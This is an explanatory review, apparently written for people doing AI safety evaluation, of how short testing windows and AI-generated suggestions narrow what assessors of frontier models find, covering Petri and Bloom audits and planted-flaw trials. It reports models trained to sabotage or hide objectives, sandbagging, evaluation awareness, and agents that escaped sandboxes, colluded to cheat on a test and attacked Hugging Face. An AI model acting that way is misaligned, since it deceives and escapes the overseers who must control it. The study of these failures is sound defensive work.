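The figures for the veterinary radiologists are imprecise because some people worked several times as fast as others, and the real difference could be more than a minute in either direction. Six doctors in the group told to answer first did not follow the procedure. Without them, that group's average rises to 723 seconds, 15 percent more than the group that had the AI from the start. In the lung study, Nair and colleagues suggest that hospitals have been slow to adopt CAD for lung scans because readers must go through each scan twice, once alone and once to check the marks. They cite a study by Beyer and colleagues in which radiologists worked faster when they saw the CAD marks at once but found no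 more nodules than when they read alone, possibly because they missed more in the shorter time.

For a manager, the comparison with the time saved by the AI draft matters more. If an analysis takes one engineer 40 hours, an engineer who goes first needs those 40 hours plus time to consider the AI's additions. Three independent engineers need 120 hours before anyone merges their lists. Only the engineer who starts from the draft can finish in 24 hours, so schedule pressure pushes a company towards the arrangement with the most narrowing. Siddique expects managers to cut less time from independent work because its design makes the need for time easier to explain. But a manager could equally see three people doing the same job and remove two of them.

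Searching before checking the tool's list still has an advantage when the deadline is fixed, because the second task gets cut short. Take again the hard risk that an assessor has a 39 percent chance of finding in an hour, and a list that takes 20 minutes to check. With half an hour in total, an assessor who checks the list first has ten minutes left to search and an 8 percent chance of finding the risk. One who searches for 20 minutes first has a 15 percent chance, but can check only half the list. A colleague who reads the document later could still catch any wrong entries in the unchecked half, but couldn't catch a missing hazard that way.

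A rule that engineers must go first is also easy to evade. A hurried engineer can list five obvious hazards, then open the AI draft and continue from it, and the finished analysis will look the same as a careful one. The software that Fogliato and colleagues used hid the AI's answers until the radiologist pressed a button, and it recorded the time spent before and after. A hazard analysis tool could do the same and save the engineer's own list, so that whoever certifies the analysis could see what the engineer had found alone.

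Tufano and colleagues advise showing AI-written code reviews last, but a team with little time could vary the order. Siddique suggests choosing an arrangement for each part of a project. Engineers assessing the elder-care robot might start from an AI draft for the battery and motors, whose failures are well documented. They could then spend the time saved writing their own list of what could go wrong between the robot and a confused or frightened person.

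## How much time evaluators of frontier models get

An assessor who searches alone before reading the tool's list needs time for both. Outside evaluators of frontier models often have about a week with a new model before its release, and sometimes only a few days.

### Days of access before release

The developer decides how long outsiders can test a model. Developers that publish this figure usually do so in the system card, a document that describes a new model and its testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures published up to April 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries may still be wrong. The list also omits models whose developers published no duration, so it may not be typical of the industry.

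The table shows nine entries from this list and one from September 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what frontier models can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. A dash means the list gives no details.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time | Access and limits |
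|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version of the model |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Included the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than 1 week each | UK AISI had an early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | – |
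| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days | Two pre-release versions; no formal assessment, because new experiments would have taken too long |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions; biology and biosecurity only |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | Model's reasoning visible; METR ran only a few tests of its own |

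Journalists reported in 2025 that developers were cutting safety testing short, and the published figures partly support this. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Outsiders tested GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. But these figures cover whole testing programmes, and the system cards don't include how long any one expert had access. METR's testing time rose from six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 to three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, then fell to ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026.

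The clearest reduction in testing time was at UK AISI, which had eight days (about six working days) with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6 less than three months later. Even this counts as time compression only if the institute was trying to examine as much as before, and the figures don't show whether it was.

Most of these windows are shorter than experts recommend. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR received a first version 20 business days before the release, but METR delivered its preliminary results after 16 business days.

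Evaluators also don't always spend their whole access period testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had access to Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Developers may also replace the model partway through, as Anthropic did when it sent Apollo a second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first.

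Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 is the best evidence of what a short window leaves out. Evaluators can run existing tests in a few days, but Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the new experiments it needed to take much longer to develop. A short window therefore favours risks that already have a test. These are the evaluator's equivalent of the risks a tool suggests. By declining, Apollo at least let readers see that something was missing, whereas a report on the standard tests alone would have looked complete.

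Evaluators who are short of time may also rely more on what the developer gives them. For its preliminary assessment of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This material can guide an evaluator's attention much as an AI draft guides an engineer's. It may also have helped METR cover far more than it could have tested in ten days, but nobody has checked whether relying on it made METR miss anything.

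### Problems that start before the final version

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late for some risks. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board to try to cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack to get the answers.

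This happened long before outsiders usually receive a model, so evaluators would have needed to be involved earlier to prevent it. Doubling the time for final tests from two weeks to four would not have prevented it.

Apollo argues that final tests fall short, partly because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. A misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished model can't examine those procedures. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar case and added that somebody could steal a powerful model before its release.

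Apollo's third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Extra days may add little, even if they come early, because they produce more observations of a model that has recognised the test. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need deeper access to deal with this, including access to the model's internal workings.

Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company during development. The Hugging Face incident supports Apollo's point about timing, but it also shows that early access isn't enough. According to Jackson and Ford, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the company missed the chance to find out what was going on. An embedded evaluator would need the time and authority to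 investigate odd observations, as well as access.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the risk that AI would take over or greatly speed up AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with a private version that METR read. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

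In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

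METR had far more time for this work than evaluators usually get with a new model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 weeks of work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

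This case shows the value of access and independence, but it is not evidence about speed. Anthropic's staff had already written down that the factor might exceed two, so METR did not find a risk that they had missed. Because METR had both versions, it was able to notice that the public one played this down. Another reader with both documents might have found the difference in an afternoon, but could have studied the public one alone for a year without finding it.

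METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. This doesn't by itself contradict the August report, because METR's estimate includes improvement from every cause, while Anthropic's figure was about AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

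METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report is a better example of a reviewer finding what a finished document left out. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The later dispute is about this same possibility. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

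The February reviewers started from the developer's account and still noticed a gap in it, so starting there doesn't always narrow what reviewers notice. They had also seen non-public material and studied the subject themselves, which may matter more than how long they spent. No one can know what they would have found without the report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. It covered a different risk from the eleven-week assessment, so comparing the two wouldn't show what difference the extra time made.

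### Waiting periods

Two plans from November 2026 would guarantee evaluators time for testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make AI more capable. Wang's proposal would set a minimum testing period that starts at 10 days.

A minimum of 10 calendar days would lengthen six of the ten windows in the table. That might still have been too short for Apollo, which received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. Anthropic's 14-day wait is slightly longer and applies to one of the internal uses that worry METR and Apollo. But it includes only ten working days, half of what the European code recommends, and doesn't cover earlier versions of the model. It also helps only if someone uses the time to look for problems.

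AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company can keep using the model, perhaps to build the next one, while everyone else sees only the previous generation. Longer testing before release could then widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders have examined.

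UK AISI describes an alternative, which is to spread out the tests. Evaluators would test a model when it first beats the previous best on general benchmarks, which could happen during training, and again after major changes to the system. They would also test it when outside developments, such as the release of a new kind of agent, might let people get more out of the model. Testing on this schedule might have given somebody a reason to look at OpenAI's models before the Hugging Face incident, although a few scheduled tests could easily have fallen on the wrong days.

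### What evaluators would do with more time

With more days, evaluators could write tests for a particular model, repeat tests that gave strange results and follow up unexpected behaviour. They could also run more of the standard tests. The choice matters because later hours help more with risks that are hard to find, but only if the assessor is still looking for them. If hurried evaluators drop secondary work first, as the auditors did, extra days should help most with that work.

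No study appears to have given evaluators of frontier models different amounts of time and counted what they missed. The claim that short windows cause them to miss risks is therefore an inference from other fields and from cases such as Apollo's. The inference is reasonable, since Apollo named work it could not do in time, but nobody knows whether ten days instead of five would reveal many more problems or hardly any. An experiment could give several teams the same model with the same planted flaws, and allow some five days, some ten and some twenty. It would show how many more flaws teams find with extra time, and whether they use that time for new searches or to repeat old tests, but the skilled labour would be expensive.

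Embedded evaluators will have more time than any of these teams. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal use. They will have less access than employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangement doesn't meet the earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

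Companies also grant such access voluntarily, and a source quoted by Axios says evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who needs another month may hesitate to ask for it. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

More time doesn't remove the influence of suggestions either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. In the pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Clear claims are easier to test and harder for a company to evade afterwards, but evaluators could spend four months on these four without looking for a danger that none of them mentions.

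OpenAI's planned work with METR allows a more open search. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. Its task explicitly includes looking for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

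## AI tools that search for dangerous behaviour in frontier models

An auditing agent can hold thousands of conversations with a new model in eight days, which a human evaluator can't do. The best documented is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Petri talks to the model, then scores and summarises what the model did. Anthropic writes that using Petri to test one idea about how a model might behave takes only minutes of hands-on effort. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

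Such a tool could narrow attention in two places. People who read the agent's findings start from the risks it suggests, as radiologists with cues do. The agent also works from suggestions, because people have told it what to look for.

### How an automated audit works

People first write seed instructions, each describing a situation for the agent to act out. One kind of seed gives the model private information that could clear somebody of blame. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds. To write them, people brainstorm ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They then drop ideas that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to be informative, and try the rest on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily.

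This filter saves effort, but it probably favours misbehaviour that existing models already show. A seed meant to catch behaviour that only the next model would show may produce nothing on today's models, and its author may conclude that it doesn't work. Anthropic advises authors to consider behaviour that would matter only in more capable models, but authors can't test those seeds on a model that behaves that way.

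Next, a model called the auditor turns each seed into a conversation. It plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls, and adapts to the replies. A classifier can flag turns that seem unrealistic for the auditor to rewrite, so that the tested model is less likely to recognise the test. Because the conversation is open-ended, it can reveal behaviour that the seed's author did not expect.

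Another model, the judge, then reads each transcript and scores it on a fixed set of dimensions, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. People see average scores and a written summary, and can read the highest-scoring transcripts.

A risk has to get through all these steps before a person reads about it. Suppose a model gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. If no seed includes such a user, no transcript will show the problem. If one does, the judge is given a single conversation with mediocre advice and has nothing to compare it with. And if the judge has no scoring dimension for unequal treatment, the transcript will get a low score and probably nobody will open it.

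The seeds also affect what the scores mean. Anthropic warns that a model's absolute score depends on the number of seeds that could bring out the behaviour, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". Adding 50 seeds about something else would lower a model's average score for deception without making the model more honest. Comparing two models on the same seeds avoids that problem, but only for the behaviour the seeds cover. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

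*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower tool, which tests for one behaviour that a researcher names. A model works out what would count as that behaviour and writes scenarios to provoke it. Further steps run the scenarios and score the results from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. A team that works this way will not measure any behaviour that Petri misses.

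OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests for known risks, adversarial auditing, and monitoring during training and use. Monitoring has an advantage because it covers situations that nobody had to invent, but someone still has to decide what the monitor should flag.

### How varied the tests are

Bloom lets researchers choose how varied a set of tests should be. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues generated sets at several settings and had a model rate the variety of each from 1 to 10. Its ratings followed the settings closely, so a model can tell a set with ten distinct scenarios from one with 50. But all the scenarios tested one kind of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a high rating for variety would give no information about behaviour that no scenario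 tested.

Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Letting the model reason for longer made no meaningful difference. The experiment covered only one topic, but it suggests that a team that wants a wider range of tests should use a second model instead of letting the first reason for longer.

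Results also depended on which model acted as the auditor, the one that holds conversations with the model being tested. In one trial, the researchers told a model to become drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. With most auditors, this model scored about six points higher for that behaviour than an ordinary model did. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the difference was about one point. A team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely had the quirk.

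Judge models agree fairly well with people. On 40 transcripts, human scores correlated at 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores and at 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But the people and the models were scoring the same named behaviours, so their agreement is not evidence that either would notice a behaviour that hadn't been named.

### Trials with planted flaws

Researchers can test an audit by planting a flaw in a model and hiding it from the auditors. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The teams could analyse its training data, look at its internal workings and observe its behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four found the objective. They also cite a trial by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could see only what the models wrote could not identify those that underperformed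 on purpose.

An experiment with a person and an agent gives a better idea of routine practice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions and ran Petri with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

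He classified all five correctly. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one that had learned the most blatant sabotage. For the other two, the judge had correctly flagged sabotage in nearly all the transcripts that contained it, but this evidence disappeared when the tool combined thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

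Some arithmetic shows how averages can hide such evidence. Suppose that 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain clear sabotage and score 9 out of 10, while the rest average 2. The overall average is then

2 + 7 × 20 / 2,100 ≈ 2.07,

which nobody would notice. Someone who reads the 50 transcripts with the highest scores will see all 20, unless more than 30 others score just as high.

Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harmless models in the trial misbehaved more than a released model, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. One harmless model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but the researcher found no other clear sabotage and put the chance that the model was a saboteur below 50 percent.

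The trial provides less evidence about unsuggested risks, because the researcher knew he was looking for saboteurs and one of the judge's dimensions was unprompted sabotage of Anthropic. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide what they were doing. More encouragingly, he found many of the incriminating transcripts by sorting on a different dimension, unprompted bizarre behaviour. This broad category, a little like the "all other problems" branch of the fault tree, worked because the judge could flag behaviour as strange without interpreting it.

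Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger trial without people. They chose 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and taught all 56 models not to confess. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

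| Who searched | Planted flaw | Found | Misses and false leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams of people | A hidden objective in one model | By 3 of 4 teams | One team missed it |
| Petri alone | Sabotage in three of five models | 1 of 3 | Missed the two that had learned subtler sabotage |
| A person reading Petri's transcripts | The same | 3 of 3 | Had some suspicion of the harmless models |
| Haiku 4.5 with ordinary chat | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | In 35.5% of runs | Rarely noticed a model that gave only praise to Anthropic researchers |
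| Haiku 4.5 with its best tool | The same | In 58.0% of runs | Gained almost nothing on the hardest models |

The table doesn't show whether people or agents are better auditors, because the flaws differed so much. Only the second and third rows, and the fourth and fifth, compare searches for the same flaws. In the saboteur trial, nobody searched without Petri's transcripts, so it's also unclear whether the transcripts drew the researcher's attention away from anything. He did miss one clue, which turned up outside the game when somebody had one of the saboteurs continue a sentence about its next deployment in a voice other than the assistant's. It wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities.

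These trials probably overstate auditors' abilities somewhat. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviour researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than behaviour that develops during ordinary training.

### An agent that reads another agent's findings

In one condition of the larger trial, the investigating agent could read Petri's results before or while it questioned a model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the first version of Petri with 106 seeds and kept the 50 transcripts that Petri rated most concerning or bizarre. The agent could see a summary of each transcript and open the full text, which is much like giving an engineer an AI draft.

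| | Without Petri's results | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Found deference to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Found excessive concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Success over all 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The fall for animal welfare looks like narrowing in an AI assessor. The agent found this behaviour nearly every time when working alone, but missed it in more than 40 percent of runs when given another agent's findings. Petri's default seeds mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, so the summaries probably said little about animals. The gain on deference and the loss on animal welfare almost cancel out, so the lower overall rate comes from the other 12 behaviours, where the agent had a net loss of about 40 successes in 768 runs when given Petri's results.

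This comparison is better controlled than most of the experiments with people. A radiologist who reads the same images twice may remember some of them, and two groups of radiologists may differ in skill. The same agent worked on the same models with and without the suggestions, starting afresh each time. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the summaries.

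The agent may also have missed more because the summaries changed how often it questioned the model and what it asked about. When it read them, it questioned the model only about a third as often as in runs without them. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. Reading the summaries did not directly use up its budget of 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which covered only what it wrote. It seems to have used that budget on the findings it already had, much as a reviewer might spend the available time on an AI's comments.

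Correct suggestions did not always help. For the model that became increasingly peppy, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Another tool altered the tested model's internal activity to make it more honest. The model then often reported misalignment it did not have, which misled the agent. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent, the worst effect of any tool that Sheshadri and colleagues describe.

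Some suggestions had the opposite effect and led the agent to test more widely. The three best tools each used a second model to write a varied set of prompts, then returned the tested model's responses. The agent succeeded in 51.6 to 58.0 percent of runs with these tools, compared with about 35 percent when it had the same techniques but had to think of the prompts itself. One of the techniques went unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

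A different tool helped by showing the agent which concepts were active inside the model. One behaviour was scepticism towards laws on AI, which the agent found in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model without the tool. With the tool, which showed concepts including AI governance and regulation, it found the behaviour in 8 of 16. The tool suggested the topic, and the agent worked out the rest by asking questions. Similarly, a comment about one missing null check led code reviewers to another.

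Raw material may widen a search, while finished findings narrow it. The code reviewers and this agent both fit that pattern, but it is inferred from only a handful of tools that also differed in other ways. Much of the tools' benefit came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and some of the tools are well suited to making a model reproduce such documents. On the models hardest to audit, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

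No trial has yet tested whether suggestions from an auditing agent lead human evaluators of frontier models to test more widely. The closest evidence comes from a study by Yu and colleagues, in which penetration testers covered more ground as a group when they had an AI agent but also tended to take the same route.

### How well models do research

Newer models may not have Haiku's weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested the general research ability of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task.

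In Epoch's tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. If they do the same when they audit other models, they would write seeds that resemble published ones and run poor tests without improving them. They would also struggle to tell which of thousands of results matter, and the saboteur trial has already shown what can happen when an agent can't do that. This is inference, because none of Epoch's tasks was a safety audit.

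*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment from the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same mistake could make a model look harmless when it had only run out of tokens. A person who read the summary would see a clear result and might not think to check the token limit.

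The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. This suggests dividing evaluation work so that agents run and score the tests people have already thought of, while people spend more of their time thinking of new ones. A team in a hurry may instead spend less time on new tests, because reading an agent's results is quick and produces something to report.

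The models in Epoch's study also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters when one developer's models evaluate each other. According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, monitor AI agents and help assess the alignment of new Claude models. An older Claude might rate a newer one's habits as normal if it shares them. This is conjecture, but Bloom provides a mild example of how a shared habit could go unnoticed. Nine of ten planted quirks clearly distinguished a model from an ordinary Claude model, but the tenth, self-promotion, did not, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

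### Which findings about people carry over

Both people and AI systems act as assessors in an automated audit. Most findings about radiologists and engineers probably apply to the people who read the results, since they are human too, although almost nobody has tested this. Each finding needs a separate argument before it can be applied to the AI agents and judges. In the table, "measured" means that a trial with planted flaws has shown the effect, and "inference" means that no such trial has.

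| Finding | People who read an agent's results | Agents and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors overlook what a list leaves out | Probable (inference) | Measured once in an agent. For a judge it follows from the rubric, since no dimension means no score |
| Checking suggestions displaces the open search | Probable (inference) | Measured once, with a third as many questions |
| The absence of a mark is reassuring | Probable (inference from mammograms) | Unknown |
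| Assessors miss more when targets are rare | Unclear, because ranking changes how often readers meet a problem | Unlikely when a judge scores each transcript separately (inference) |
| Tired assessors find less | Probable (inference from CT scans) | Does not apply |
| Assessors stick to earlier findings | Probable (inference, from mixed evidence) | Some evidence, needs a direct test |
| Assessors who share a draft find the same things | Probable (inference from code review) | Probable, above all for copies of one model (inference) |

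The effect of fatigue is the clearest example of a finding about people that doesn't apply to AI judges. Radiologists found fewer polyps late in the day, but an AI judge needn't get worse between its first transcript and its 2,000th, because each can go to a fresh copy of the model. An agent can still go wrong in a very long investigation if it loses track of what it has done, which calls for remedies such as better notes or a restart rather than rest.

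Rare targets are harder to classify. Someone reading transcripts at random would find almost all of them harmless and might grow careless, as people do when they search for rare weapons or cancers. Readers who start with the transcripts the judge scored highest see problems often, which should keep them alert. But this only helps with problems the judge scored highly. The rest are mixed in with the many harmless transcripts, which readers must either search or skip.

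Agents show some sign of sticking to earlier findings. In 2025, an agent played the hidden-objective game that the four human teams had played. It tended to fixate on its first ideas and won only 13 percent of the time. When its makers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. This improvement doesn't show how much fixation mattered, because more attempts would have raised the chance of success even without it.

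Researchers could easily test this directly by having copies of one agent examine the same model. They would give some copies a true finding about a minor flaw, some a false one and some nothing, then count how often each group found a second, unrelated flaw. If agents are prone to satisfaction of search, as people are, even the true finding should make them find the second flaw less often. Researchers can't control this experiment as well with people, because people differ from each other and can't forget the answer.

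### Practices that evaluators could test

Before opening an agent's results, evaluators could each write down what might be wrong with the model and how it might show, and save the list. Evidence is mixed on whether looking unaided first keeps people from narrowing their search, so an organisation should test whether it works. It could randomly assign evaluators to write a list or go straight to the results, give them equal time, and count how many planted flaws each group finds that the agent missed.

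An unaided agent run costs very little. If two runs are independent, we can use the figures from Sheshadri and colleagues to estimate roughly what different pairs of runs would find.

| Two runs of the agent | Find deference to users | Find concern for animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both without Petri's results | 46% | Over 99% |
| One without, one with | 74% | 97% |
| Both with Petri's results | 87% | 82% |

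The estimates are too high because some versions of each model were harder to audit than others, and a second run would often fail on the same ones. The mixed pair is still a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which behaviour to expect, since it comes fairly close to the best result on both.

Agents that work separately should also differ from one another. On the model that was sceptical of AI laws, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. At those rates, it would take 33 independent chat runs to have the same chance of at least one success as a single run with the tool, and someone would have to sort through 330 guesses. One success in 16 gives a very uncertain estimate, but running more copies of an agent clearly can't replace using a different approach.

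A team could have two different models each write seeds from only a description of the new model and its intended use, without seeing the other's seeds or the standard collection. The team could then plant flaws and compare what this pair finds with what two agents find when they share seeds. Shared seeds also matter between organisations. If a developer and an outside evaluator both use Petri's default seeds, they may agree that a model looks safe only because they ran similar tests.

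Evaluators would also need to reserve time for unsuggested risks, because the ranked list will otherwise take all of it. Part of that time could go on reading transcripts at random. Suppose again that 20 of 2,100 transcripts show a problem, but one that the judge has no dimension for. They will mostly have ordinary scores and so will rarely reach the top of the list. Someone who reads *n* transcripts at random has a chance of about

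1 − (1 − *n* / 2,100)^20

of seeing at least one of them. That is 38 percent for 50 transcripts and 77 percent for 150. The reader would still have to recognise the problem, and two or three strange replies are easy to dismiss. A rarer problem would need far more reading, and a problem that no seed provokes won't appear in any transcript, so some of the reserved time should go on talking to the model without any seeds.

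Setting aside half a day of a one-week audit to look for risks the tool didn't suggest leaves less time for reading the top of its list, where the saboteurs were. A trial could divide evaluators' time in different ways and count both the suggested and unsuggested flaws they find, since finding one more unsuggested risk does not make up for missing a saboteur.

To measure any of this, researchers need to plant flaws that the judge's rubric doesn't cover. In the saboteur trial, the judge had a dimension for exactly what the researchers had planted. In a harder trial, one group would choose the flaws and another would write the seeds and the judge's dimensions, with no contact between them. Half the flaws could match a dimension and the rest none. If the two sets were equally easy to find without the tool, the difference in detection rates would show how much an audit depends on somebody having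 thought of the risk beforehand. The researchers would first have to check that the sets are equally easy, using evaluators who have neither seeds nor scores.

Researchers could also use agents to run an experiment missing from the research on people, varying both the time allowed and the suggestions. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their agent, so they could halve the agent's budget of 25,000 tokens and test whether seeing Petri's results then makes it miss more of the behaviours those results don't mention. A smaller budget differs from a human deadline in that it causes no stress and the agent may not even know about it, so the test would show whether narrowing gets worse simply because there is less room to search. Experiments with people have not been able to separate this effect from the effects of pressure.
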